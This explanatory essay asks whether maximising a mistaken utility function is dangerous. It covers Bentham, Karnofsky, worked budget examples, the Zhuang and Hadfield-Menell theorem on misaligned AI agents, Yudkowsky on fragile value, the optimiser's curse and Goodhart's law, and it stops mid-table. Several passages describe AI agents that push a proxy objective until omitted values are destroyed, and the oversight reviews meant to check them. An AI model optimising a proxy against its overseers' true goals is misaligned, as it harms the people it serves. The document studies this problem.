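# Is maximising utility dangerous when the utility function is wrong?

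## The argument and the terms it uses

Utilitarianism is a family of ethical theories on which the right act is the one that produces the most good, added up over everyone it affects. Jeremy Bentham gave the theory its classic form in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), and by then he had already heard people call it dangerous. One version of that complaint is that an agent who always picks the act that scores highest on the theory's account of the good will turn a mistake in that account into a large harm, and will have no way of noticing. The same worry applies to any other agent that scores outcomes and picks the highest.

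### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Agents rarely know for certain which outcome an act will bring, so decision theorists weight each number by its probability. The formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

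Here A is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Expected-utility maximisation means choosing the act for which this sum is highest.

In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. She scores getting wet at 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 5, and staying dry without one at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the forecast and her ranking of the three outcomes stay the same but the scores change to 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

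The entry uses this pair to explain why the spacing between utilities matters as well as their order. The same numbers also illustrate the problem with a wrong utility function. If the first set is correct but the walker calculates with the second, she leaves the umbrella behind. By the correct numbers, her expected utility is then 4, when taking the umbrella would have given her 5. Her arithmetic and her beliefs about the rain were both correct. The loss is small because she had only two options and the worse one risked only a wet coat.

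Whether a utility function can be wrong depends on what its numbers measure. Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now use it to represent the agent's own preferences, so a function is wrong only if it misrepresents what the agent prefers. The philosopher John Broome takes utilities to measure how good outcomes objectively are. The argument about danger depends on something like Broome's reading, which allows an agent to know exactly what it wants and still be mistaken about what is good.

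### Consequentialism, utilitarianism and maximising

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, and it leaves open which consequences are good. Under the broad definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, even the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas counts as consequentialist. The entry divides classic utilitarianism, one form of consequentialism, into eleven claims, including that pleasure is the only good and that only the best available act is right. A theorist can drop most of these claims one at a time.

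Expected-utility maximisation, by contrast, is a rule for choosing under uncertainty and has no moral content of its own, so a burglar can follow it. Consequentialists can reject the rule if they hold, for instance, that an act need only be good enough. The argument concerns an agent who combines the two by holding a definite account of the good and habitually doing whatever scores highest on it.

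It also matters whether the agent uses the account as a criterion of rightness, which is the standard that makes an act right, or as a decision procedure, which is the method the agent uses to choose. The two may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of investing, where total return is what makes a stock a good investment, but the best way to get a good return may be to buy an index fund and stop calculating. Most utilitarians offer their theory as a criterion. Bentham did not expect people to run his calculation before every moral judgment, and later "two-level" utilitarians built theories around this distinction. A wrong objective does harm mainly when it is used as a decision procedure, because a criterion does no harm unless it influences someone's choices.

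### How an objective can be wrong

In this report, an agent's working objective is the utility function it uses. The true objective is what matters, even if no one can state it or no single function could capture it. The two can differ in at least five ways.

The working objective may have an omitted value, which is something that matters but has no place in the objective. For example, negative utilitarianism in its simplest form rightly counts pain and other bad things, but gives no credit for good ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems to follow that a government should painlessly kill everyone it can, since the dead feel no pain.

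A utility function can also include everything that matters but give something the wrong weight. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how much of its potential value the future might lose, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) list the trade-off between happiness and suffering and the discount on later benefits among the things that future decision-makers could get wrong. A discount of 2 per cent a year leaves a benefit 150 years away with about 5 per cent of the weight it would have today.

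The utility curve can have the wrong shape. Daniel Bernoulli's example from 1738 is a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and carries a 50 per cent chance of 20,000. An agent whose utility rises in a straight line with money buys the ticket, because its expected payout is 10,000. That is reasonable for a rich man but foolish for a pauper, to whom losing 9,000 would matter far more than gaining 11,000. If the straight line has no upper limit, the agent ends up in expected-value fanaticism, letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh any ordinary certain good. The shape also depends on how the ingredients of utility combine. J. J. C. Smart, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), offered what he admitted was a very rough analogy: for John Stuart Mill pleasantness works like x in the product x × y × z, and for G. E. Moore like x in (x + 1) × y × z. If y and z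 are 10 and x is zero, Mill's total is 0 and Moore's is 100, so they would disagree completely about a joyless life of learning despite using the same list of ingredients.

A fourth kind of error is to leave out a group that matters. Evan Williams (2015) uses pigs as an example in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing the hundred million pigs that Americans slaughter each year is as wrong as killing a million people. The opposite mistake is also possible, and it is harmful if people make large sacrifices for beings that turn out not to matter.

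Finally, the sign may be reversed, so that the agent works to increase what it ought to reduce. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of settling other star systems. A planet full of flourishing lives is a great improvement on bare rock on some views, but filling the galaxy would be a catastrophe on some environmentalist and suffering-focused ones.

False beliefs about facts enter the formula through P, not through U. Williams imagines two anti-Semites who both advocate genocide, one from a false belief about what justice requires and the other from a false belief in a conspiracy. He finds them about equally guilty, but only the first has a mistaken objective. The distinction matters because the formula handles doubt about facts fairly well. In Frank Jackson's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor can prescribe drug A, which relieves a skin complaint,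 or choose between B and C, one of which cures it while the other kills the patient. She can't tell which is which. If a cure scores 100, relief 90 and death 0, drug A is worth 90 and the others are worth 50 each, so she prescribes A. The formula includes her ignorance as a probability, but it has no such place for doubt about whether 100, 90 and 0 are the right numbers. That doubt is moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral view is correct, and an agent has to add it deliberately.

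### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument is short.

1. The working objective is probably wrong in some way.
2. Maximising enlarges the error: the harder an agent pushes up the score, the further the result falls short of what the true objective would favour.
3. The maximiser gets no warning, because it judges every result by the same faulty objective.
4. So an agent who maximises is likely to do great harm.

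The first premise mixes history with moral judgment. Williams gives two arguments for something close to it. The first is that nearly every past society had serious moral blind spots, so ours probably does too. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised for having abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. The second argument is arithmetic. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of 15 independent moral propositions should be only about 46 per cent sure that all of them are true (0.95 to the power of 15). This figure does not carry over directly to utility functions, because Williams is writing about a society's practices and some of the mistakes on his list are factual. Opinions that share a source are also not independent, which would raise the figure. Williams still thinks 46 per cent is too high, because a full list would run well past 15 items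 and some pairs of mistakes exclude each other. Punishment may be too harsh or too lenient, for example, and either would be a disaster. These arguments make the premise easy to accept, but "wrong in some way" is a weak claim that even a working objective with a trivial error would satisfy.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is partly mathematical and partly empirical. As the umbrella case showed, the harm from an error depends on the kind of error and on the agent's options. There is some reason to expect the harm to grow with the agent's power. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the main accounts of wellbeing (good experiences, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship) have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education serve all of them. A civilisation able to design new kinds of beings could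 satisfy one account and lose nearly everything on another. Smart had made the same point using experiments in which psychologists wired rats so that pressing a lever stimulated the brain. Some rats pressed it for hours and ignored food. Smart thought that in ordinary life a pure hedonist and an admirer of the higher pleasures would both favour poetry over pushpin, a children's game, but that they would disagree if everyone could have a safe electrode for the evenings.

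These examples apply to total optimisation, which means rearranging everything within reach to get the highest possible score. They don't obviously apply to marginal optimisation, which means making the best small change to the present state and leaving everything else as it is. They also don't establish where over-optimisation begins, which is the point after which increasing the working objective further lowers the true objective.

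The third premise is almost a matter of logic for an agent that only does the calculation, since the formula ranks acts by U and has no step that tests U. People and institutions have consciences, critics and rivals, so whether they get a warning is an empirical question. The conclusion also depends on two unstated premises, that the agent has enough power to do great harm and that this harm is worse than what people with equally mistaken values do when they don't maximise.

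### Bentham's answer

In a note to his first chapter, Bentham wrote that he had heard it said of the principle of utility that "it is dangerous on certain occasions to consult it". He replied that this amounts to saying it is "not consonant to utility, to consult utility", which he took for a contradiction. In the paragraph above the note, he argued that anyone who attacks the principle unknowingly draws their reasons from the principle itself, and so proves at most that somebody has misapplied it.

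By July 1822 Bentham had changed his mind about the remark. In an addition to the note, he identified the speaker as Alexander Wedderburn, a law officer of the Crown and later Lord Chancellor, who made the remark soon after Bentham's *Fragment on Government* appeared in 1776. Bentham now called it "shrewd and perfectly true", because a principle that makes the greatest happiness of the greatest number the only proper end of government is dangerous to governments that exist for the benefit of a few, and to a Chancellor with £25,000 a year and 500 church sinecures to hand out.

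Both answers assume that utility is the right standard. The first answer is too quick even against a critic who accepts that assumption, because consulting utility is a procedure, and a procedure can do badly by its own criterion. An investor who chases returns, for example, can earn less as a result. Derek Parfit held that a theory can be self-effacing in this way without being self-refuting. The first answer fails altogether against a critic who says the working objective is wrong. That critic claims that maximising the working objective is dangerous by the standard of the true objective, which is not a contradiction because the two objectives are different.

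Bentham replied that a critic who appeals to some standard other than happiness must say what it is. He suspected that it would turn out to be the critic's own unfounded sentiment, "what in another person he might be apt to call caprice". But this is an argument that happiness is the true objective, and it does not help an agent who accepts it and is mistaken.

### Karnofsky's essay

Holden Karnofsky, a sympathiser who was then a funder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, made a recent version of the argument in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, and many of them lean towards utilitarianism. Karnofsky argues that maximising any one thing, X, is dangerous by default because it means putting everything else aside, which is a terrible idea "unless you're really sure you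 have the right X". He also argues that EA tries to maximise something its own members can't define or measure and have large disagreements about.

He then predicts what would happen if people embraced the idea without reservation. The movement would split into hostile camps, since some members think the long-run future is better the more people it contains and others think nearly the opposite. Integrity would also suffer. Even if 80 per cent of utilitarians concluded that their theory supports honesty, the 20 per cent who concluded otherwise would make the community unusually dishonest and might change the calculation for everyone else. He also expects that individuals would be bad friends and narrow thinkers.

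Karnofsky offers these as intuitions about a hypothetical community and has no data for them. He thinks real effective altruists mostly avoid the pitfalls because of their moderation, not their principles. A commenter on the essay suggested instead that confusion about the objective may keep them safe, because people who are unsure what the good is hedge. The harms Karnofsky predicts, such as broken promises and feuding factions, are bad but fall short of the great harm in the numbered argument's conclusion.

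Karnofsky anticipates Bentham's reply, which is that being trustworthy and keeping options open help with nearly any objective, so a correct maximiser would avoid the pitfalls. He partly agrees, since he thinks the pitfalls would be bad for most plausible objectives. But he doubts that the case for good behaviour is compelling enough, or widely enough accepted, to restrain everyone, and a minority behaving badly can do a lot of damage. In an appendix, he states the full objection as a dilemma. If the pitfalls are bad for the right objective, proper maximising would avoid them, and if they aren't, perhaps they are not bad. He responds that honesty seems to him good in itself and not only useful, and that he would distrust an argument against it even if the reasoning looked sound. He also responds that spreading a goal can be bad for that goal.

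The second response refutes the charge of contradiction, but Bentham could accept that response and keep his principle. The response is about which ideas to teach and which procedures to use, and a utilitarian can decide both by asking what produces the most happiness. Several commenters made this point, saying that if a procedure leads to bad outcomes, consequentialists have a good reason to choose another one.

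The response about honesty is more fundamental because it appeals to a value outside the function. Bentham would have called that appeal caprice. A less strict consequentialist can include honesty in the function, for example by counting false belief as bad in itself, and carry on maximising. This kind of repair works for values that somebody has already named. But Karnofsky's worry, like Williams's, extends to things that may matter in ways nobody has yet seen, and advice to maximise correctly does not help an agent find them.

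## What happens to values the objective leaves out

An agent has no reason to protect something that its working objective leaves out, and will use it up whenever doing so raises the score even slightly. The harm may be small or unlimited, depending on how the things that matter combine in the true utility function.

### One budget, two goods

Suppose an agent divides a budget of 100 between two goods, x and y, each costing 1 per unit. The true value of a division is √x + √y, so the goods count equally and each extra unit of a good adds less than the last. At the start, x is 10 and y is 90, which is worth √10 + √90 ≈ 12.65.

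If the working objective counts only x, the agent moves the whole budget to x. True value rises at first because x was scarce, so the first unit moved adds 0.15 through x and removes 0.05 through y. True value peaks at 14.14 when x reaches 50, and over-optimisation begins there. It returns to its starting value of 12.65 at x = 90 and falls to 10 at x = 100, about a fifth below the start. Over the same shift, the agent's score rises steadily from 10 to 100.

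| x | y | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.65 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.95 | 4.60 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | falls without limit |

If true value is √x + √y, the loss is limited, because 100 units of x are still worth 10 when no y remains. If true value is ln x + ln y, the loss has no limit. The total is 4.60 when one unit of y remains, about 0 when a hundredth of a unit remains, and about −4.6 when a ten-thousandth remains. An agent that counts only x keeps converting y into x, because each bit it converts still adds a little to its score.

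The harm also depends on both goods drawing on the same budget. If y had its own 90 units, which the agent couldn't use, raising x to 100 would lift true value to 19.49, and leaving y out of the objective would do no harm.

### A wrong weight

Now suppose the agent counts both goods but gives √x a weight of 1.2 when the true weight is 1. It shifts budget between them until one more unit spent on either good would raise its score by the same amount, which happens when 1.2/√x = 1/√y. It then spends 59 on x and 41 on y. The true value is 14.08, which is 0.4 per cent below the best possible value of 14.14.

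The loss is small because the utility curve is nearly flat around its peak, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Setting the weight on x 10 per cent too high reduces utility by about 0.1 per cent. A weight of 2 sends 80 units to x and lowers utility by 5 per cent, and only at a weight of 3 does the agent return to its starting utility of 12.65. Leaving y out altogether is the limiting case, in which x counts infinitely more than y.

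An agent can therefore miss the best result without doing damage. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an agent's results with a baseline, the value the world would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. The agent with a weight of 1.2 misses the best result but finishes well above the baseline of 12.65, while the agent that ignores y finishes below it. A result below the baseline isn't necessarily a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase also finishes below it. Marklund and colleagues measure how catastrophic a result is by how much of the world's existing benefit the agent undoes.

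Wrong weights do more harm when values are linear, meaning that each unit of a good is worth as much as the last. Suppose an agent divides 100 units between x and y, and true value is x + 1.1y. The best division puts everything into y and is worth 110. An agent that gives x a weight of 1.2 puts everything into x and gets 100, which is less than the 109 it started with. Maximising a linear objective generally puts the whole budget into one good, so an error in the weights either changes nothing or moves the entire budget to the wrong good. The loss is still limited, because an error of a factor of 1.2 can reverse the choice only if the two goods are within a factor of 1.2 of each other in value. The agent therefore loses at most a sixth of the best result. The loss from omitting a good has no such limit. If a unit of y were worth ten units of x, an agent that counted only x would get 100 when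 it could have had 1,000.

The most harmful kind of weighting error is to treat values as linear when they aren't. Suppose an agent divides 100 units between x and y, and the true value is √x + √y. If the agent scores divisions by 1.01x + y, it puts everything into x and achieves a true value of 10, the same as if it had ignored y. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents that count everything that matters and always prefer more of each good, but may trade one good against another at the wrong rates. Such an agent ends up somewhere on the frontier, the set of states in which nobody can increase one good without reducing another. The paper proves that a result as bad as any given level is possible exactly when some point on the frontier is that bad. In its example, a restaurant manager cares about both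 the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. For some ways of caring about both, the manager's ideal is the largest possible number of meals and no satisfaction at all. The theorem shows that such objectives exist, but gives no estimate of how often anyone would adopt one.

Cross and colleagues also show that an objective can be right about nearly every outcome and still be disastrous. In another of their examples, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible outcomes. It scores three of them correctly, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth is a train crash with a true value of 0, but the agent scores it at 1 and so causes the crash. A limit on the largest error protects against this, because a maximiser may choose the one outcome it has misjudged. If the agent's score for every outcome is within some distance d of the true value, the outcome it picks can be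 at most 2d worse than the best one, since it may overrate its choice by d and underrate the best by d. In a companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross accepts that such a guarantee rules out the worst cases but doubts that anyone could provide it, because changing the scores of a few outcomes is enough to break it. An agent that leaves out y is wrong by the whole value of y, which is at most 10 in the square-root example and has no limit in the logarithmic one.

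### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which any omission becomes as costly as the logarithmic one. They describe a principal, who is the person with the true objective, and an agent that acts on the principal's behalf. They assume that:

- The state of the world consists of L attributes, and the principal's utility rises continuously with each of them.
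- Resources are limited. Every state has a cost that rises with each attribute, and only states within a fixed limit are feasible.
- Each attribute has a floor, a lowest value it can take.
- The agent's working objective rises with some of the attributes, ignores at least one, and never changes.
- The agent changes the world gradually, always through feasible states, and in the end pushes its objective as high as the resources allow.

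If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective omits is at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

This doesn't yet prove that the principal is worse off, because the floor might still be good. The main theorem adds two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, if the agent keeps pushing the world in any direction, it eventually runs out of resources or makes things worse than that level. The second is that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under the first condition, the agent will eventually reduce the principal's utility to any given level, however low, if the floor is low enough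 for that level. This holds for every incomplete objective and every route the agent might take.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It holds whenever the attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and cost always rises at or above some minimum rate. The logarithmic example also satisfies the condition if the attributes are ln x and ln y, since ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Whichever two of the four they tell the system to maximise, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by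 Marklund and the same co-authors, contains related theorems about highly capable agents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is for the principal to inspect the world at regular intervals and then give the agent a new objective, keep the old one or switch the agent off. Regular reviews alone guarantee nothing, because the agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one before the first review. They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it can use for counted ones. The principal then includes in the objective the attributes on which a unit of resources would currently do the most good. Close to the present state, any efficient increase in that objective also increases true utility.

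In the square-root example, an extra unit of x is initially worth three times as much as an extra unit of y, so the principal tells the agent to count x. The advantage disappears at x = 50, and the principal stops there. An agent that moves five units between reviews reaches 50 exactly, but one that moves ninety uses up all of y before the next review, so the guarantee also requires a limit on how fast the agent changes the world.

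Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that holds every omitted attribute constant. That prevents the harm, but in the two-good example it also prevents any improvement, because y already takes up 90 of the 100 units. They prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state if, at each review, the principal picks the attributes where resources do the most and the least good, and the agent holds all others constant.

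Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a principal who follows this procedure must be able to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that people use incomplete objectives precisely because they can't do this. A review also can't add a value that the principal has never noticed.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem does not guarantee harm when the floors are high. Suppose a law in the two-good example forbids anyone to reduce y below 20. The agent that counts only x then stops at x = 80, where true value is 13.42, higher than at the start. Neth makes the same point with an example in which maximising happiness and ignoring beauty produces a world worth about 4.25. That is a disaster if the world starts at 6, but a modest improvement if it starts at 4.

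It also does not apply when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The square-root example falls outside it for this reason, even though the agent does real damage there. Neth thinks this exclusion is a defect in the condition. An unlimited utility scale can be squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of outcomes. The agent would do the same thing to the world, but the loss would no longer be "arbitrarily" large. Whether a loss counts as "arbitrarily" large therefore depends on the scale as well as on what happens. The scale matters when outcomes are uncertain, as the umbrella example showed, but a principal watching a single certain decline mostly wants to know whether the result is worse than the starting point.

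Leaving out a value is also harmless in some linear cases. If true value is x + 2y and the budget is 5, an agent that counts only y still divides the budget in the best possible way, because each unit spent on y always adds more value than a unit spent on x. The result depends on which value is omitted, since counting only x would produce half as much true value. The theorem also describes where the agent ends up if it never stops, but not how long that takes. An agent with modest powers may never reach the point where true value starts to fall.

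Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. An agent that fully maximises an incomplete objective must then leave things worse than they are today. The square-root example meets this condition, since today's state is worth 12.65 and no division that leaves y at zero is worth more than 10. With the legal minimum of 20, the example fails the condition and the agent does no harm. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, so even people who doubt that value can be expressed in numbers can use it.

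It also turns the mathematical question into an ethical one, which is whether there is anything whose loss would make the world worse than it is now, no matter how much people gained of everything else.

### How many values there are

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, imagines powerful minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without the human dislike of repetition finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. A third values everything humans value except conscious experience, and fills the universe with real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the last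 case is possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three values he thinks would be worst to lose. He adds that if an alien species had evolved only these three, humans might want to be friends with it. That is a much less demanding standard than getting every human value right.

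Yudkowsky expects omissions because people care about many things for their own sake. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) he argues that evolution gave people "a thousand shards of desire", and that a mother does not derive her love for her daughter from a more basic principle. He had met many people who believed that one simple goal, such as maximising complexity, would be enough for a superintelligent machine. When he asked those who proposed complexity about parental love, they answered that family relationships are complex, so the machine would encourage them. Yudkowsky replies that a machine built to maximise complexity would look for something more complex than a family, and that people who defend complexity by saying it leads to love have revealed that love is what they value.

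The second reply works against people who care about love for its own sake but have persuaded themselves that only happiness matters, but not against a consistent hedonist, who says that love matters only because it makes people happy and accepts the implications. Bentham would not have regarded the mind with pleasant but false feelings as a failure. Yudkowsky's evidence is about human psychology, and it bears on the true objective only if what people value for its own sake is some guide to what is good. Most critics of utilitarianism and many consequentialists believe that it is.

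His examples also depend on how values combine. Suppose the true value of a division is x multiplied by y. The starting division is then worth 900, the best division is worth 2,500, and a world without y is worth nothing, however much x it contains. Smart attributed this structure to Mill, and it ranks all divisions that include both goods in the same order as ln x + ln y. If the true value is instead the sum of the square roots of x and y, a world without y has lost something important but is still worth having. Yudkowsky's minds are disturbing because consciousness plausibly multiplies the value of other things. A discovery or a friendship may be worth nothing if nobody experiences it. It is less obvious that beauty or privacy works this way.

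Cross observes that every example in *Value is Fragile* removes a whole dimension of value. Yudkowsky concludes more broadly that any future not shaped by a detailed and reliable copy of human values will contain almost nothing of worth. But the agent that gave x a weight of 1.2 also worked from an imperfect copy, and it lost 0.4 per cent. The examples therefore support a claim about missing values much better than one about slightly wrong values.

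### Goods that rise together

In ordinary experience, improving one good thing usually improves others. Healthier people tend to be happier, better educated and freer, so an agent that valued only health might seem unlikely to do much harm to these other goods.

Goods rise together partly because the total budget grows. If the agent in the square-root example increased the budget from 100 to 400 and spent all of it on x, true value would be 20, well above the starting point. Any budget over 160 spent this way would exceed the starting value. Growth is therefore a serious reply to the argument wherever it is easy and values add up in this way. If values multiply, no amount of growth makes up for losing y completely.

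Another reason is that one good is useful for producing the other. Suppose every two units of x require one unit of y to maintain them. An agent that cares only about x will then keep a third of its budget in y, and true value will be 13.94. But the agent keeps only as much y as it needs to maintain x. If a new technology allows one unit of y to maintain twenty units of x, it reduces y to about 5 and true value falls to 11.94, below where it began. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about boredom. He accepts that any efficient agent will explore to some extent, because exploring helps it find better options. But he expects most such agents to explore only as much as is worthwhile, and then to repeat the best option they have found.

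Past correlations are weak evidence about how far this protection extends. In the original example, someone who watched only while x rose from 10 to 50 would see true value rise with it and have no sign that the relationship was about to reverse. Neth describes a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its research improves at first, but later its members stop caring whether their papers are original or significant, which nobody is counting, and publish many variations on the same one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the extreme version, in which strong optimisation makes the true objective fall as the working objective rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Neth argues that the correlation lasts only until the agent finds it worthwhile to take resources from whatever it doesn't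 count.

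## Why the option that scores highest is often overrated

An agent that picks the highest-scoring option can go wrong even if its objective leaves nothing out. Every estimate of an option's value contains some error, so the option that scores highest usually does so partly because it is good and partly because the agent overrates it.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in the work of analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, the recommended project will tend to turn out worse than its estimate, because a project is more likely to have the highest estimate if the analysts overestimated it.

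In the simplest case, every option is truly worth 0 and the errors in the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With three options, the highest score then overestimates its option's value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate grows to about 1.5 with 10 options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to score highest. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. When that distance equals the standard deviation of the errors, the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. The original article put the overestimate at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced that figure to a mistake in their simulation. The overestimate is larger than they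 first reported and shrinks more slowly as the gap between options grows.

This also happens in practice. Companies test product changes in randomised trials and launch the ones that do best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the estimates for those changes are often too high.

An option that turns out worse than expected can still be a good choice. Suppose an agent ranks 100 options whose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in its estimates are equally large. On average, the highest-scoring option scores 3.5 but is worth 1.8, about half its score. A random pick would be worth 0 on average, and a choice made with perfect knowledge would be worth 2.5. So far, the optimiser's curse gives the agent a reason to expect less from the highest-scoring option, but no reason to choose a different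 one.

### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the agent already knows about how good such options usually are. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, and the errors are independent of the true values, Bayes' rule gives

corrected estimate = m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here V is the raw estimate, m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values and s is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example with 100 options, τ and s are both 1, so w is a half and the winner's estimate shrinks from 3.5 to 1.8, which is right on average.

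When all the errors are equally large, the correction lowers the agent's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the choice when some estimates have larger errors than others. Suppose an agent has 100 well-studied plans, with errors of 0.5, and 100 speculative ones, with errors of 2, and true values in both groups are spread as before. The top speculative plan scores 5.6 on average and the top well-studied plan 2.8, so an agent that trusts raw scores will nearly always choose a speculative plan. But w is 0.2 for the speculative plans and 0.8 for the well-studied ones, so the top speculative plan is worth 1.1 on average and the top well-studied plan 2.2.

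The agent needs values for m, τ and s. Statisticians often use a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole set of estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes another article that used this approach a year after Smith and Winkler's. The approach works well for a company that tests web pages, because the company can estimate the likely size of its errors from the number of visitors. Someone who estimates the moral value of a plan has no such figure, since nobody has ever checked a moral estimate against the true value.

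If the agent underestimates its errors, it corrects too little. An agent that thinks its errors are 0.5 when they are really 1 will use a w of 0.8 and correct the winner's score from 3.5 to 2.8, which is still 1.1 too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes a similar failure when an agent assumes that true values are more spread out than they are. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that recommends the Bayesian remedy, objected that the corrected figures still depend on earlier guesses about values and errors, and so might hide old mistakes.

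A wrong utility function causes a further problem because the same error can affect many options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that adds the same amount to every option is harmless, since the ranking stays the same. But an agent that overvalues obedience will overrate every plan that produces a lot of it. If the agent also uses that function to estimate how good plans usually are, the correction will shrink its estimates towards an average that contains the same mistake.

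### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal when someone optimises the measure.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse. A foundation that funds whichever charity has the highest estimate of lives saved will select partly for good charities and partly for estimates that happen to be too high. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat: "just use Bayes!"

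Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails in extreme ones. The agent's rule may always have been too simple, but the error was too small to notice in ordinary conditions. Or the world may change beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the gauge reads too low. People who get more of what they want are usually better off, but an official who measured welfare only by whether people get what they want could get a perfect score by conditioning them to want only what they already have. The agent that counted x and ignored y went wrong in much the same way. Bayes' rule helps less here, because the agent would need a sound prior belief about conditions nobody has observed.

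In causal Goodhart, the agent's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which raises their marks but makes the marks a worse measure of anything else. They also point out that the agent need not have misunderstood the original relationship. Someone may know exactly where the wind blows hardest and build so many windmills there that the wind drops. A political example would be a ruler who bans complaints after noticing that contented nations complain little.

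Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In the standard story, the British in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Similarly, a donor who paid orphanages for each resident child would give the managers a reason to recruit children whose parents are alive.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the Bayesian formula, each extra point of raw score adds w points of expected true value. Since w is never negative, searching harder for a high score may gain little but does no harm. This result depends on the bell curve, in which very large errors almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such errors are still rare but much more common.

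Suppose that the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 1 and that the agent estimates them perfectly, except for one plan in 1,000. For that plan, a blunder adds an enormous amount to the score, regardless of how good the plan is. In any list that contains blunders, the plan with the largest one then scores highest. The table compares this agent with one whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

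| Plans compared | True value of winner, bell-curve errors | True value of winner, rare blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

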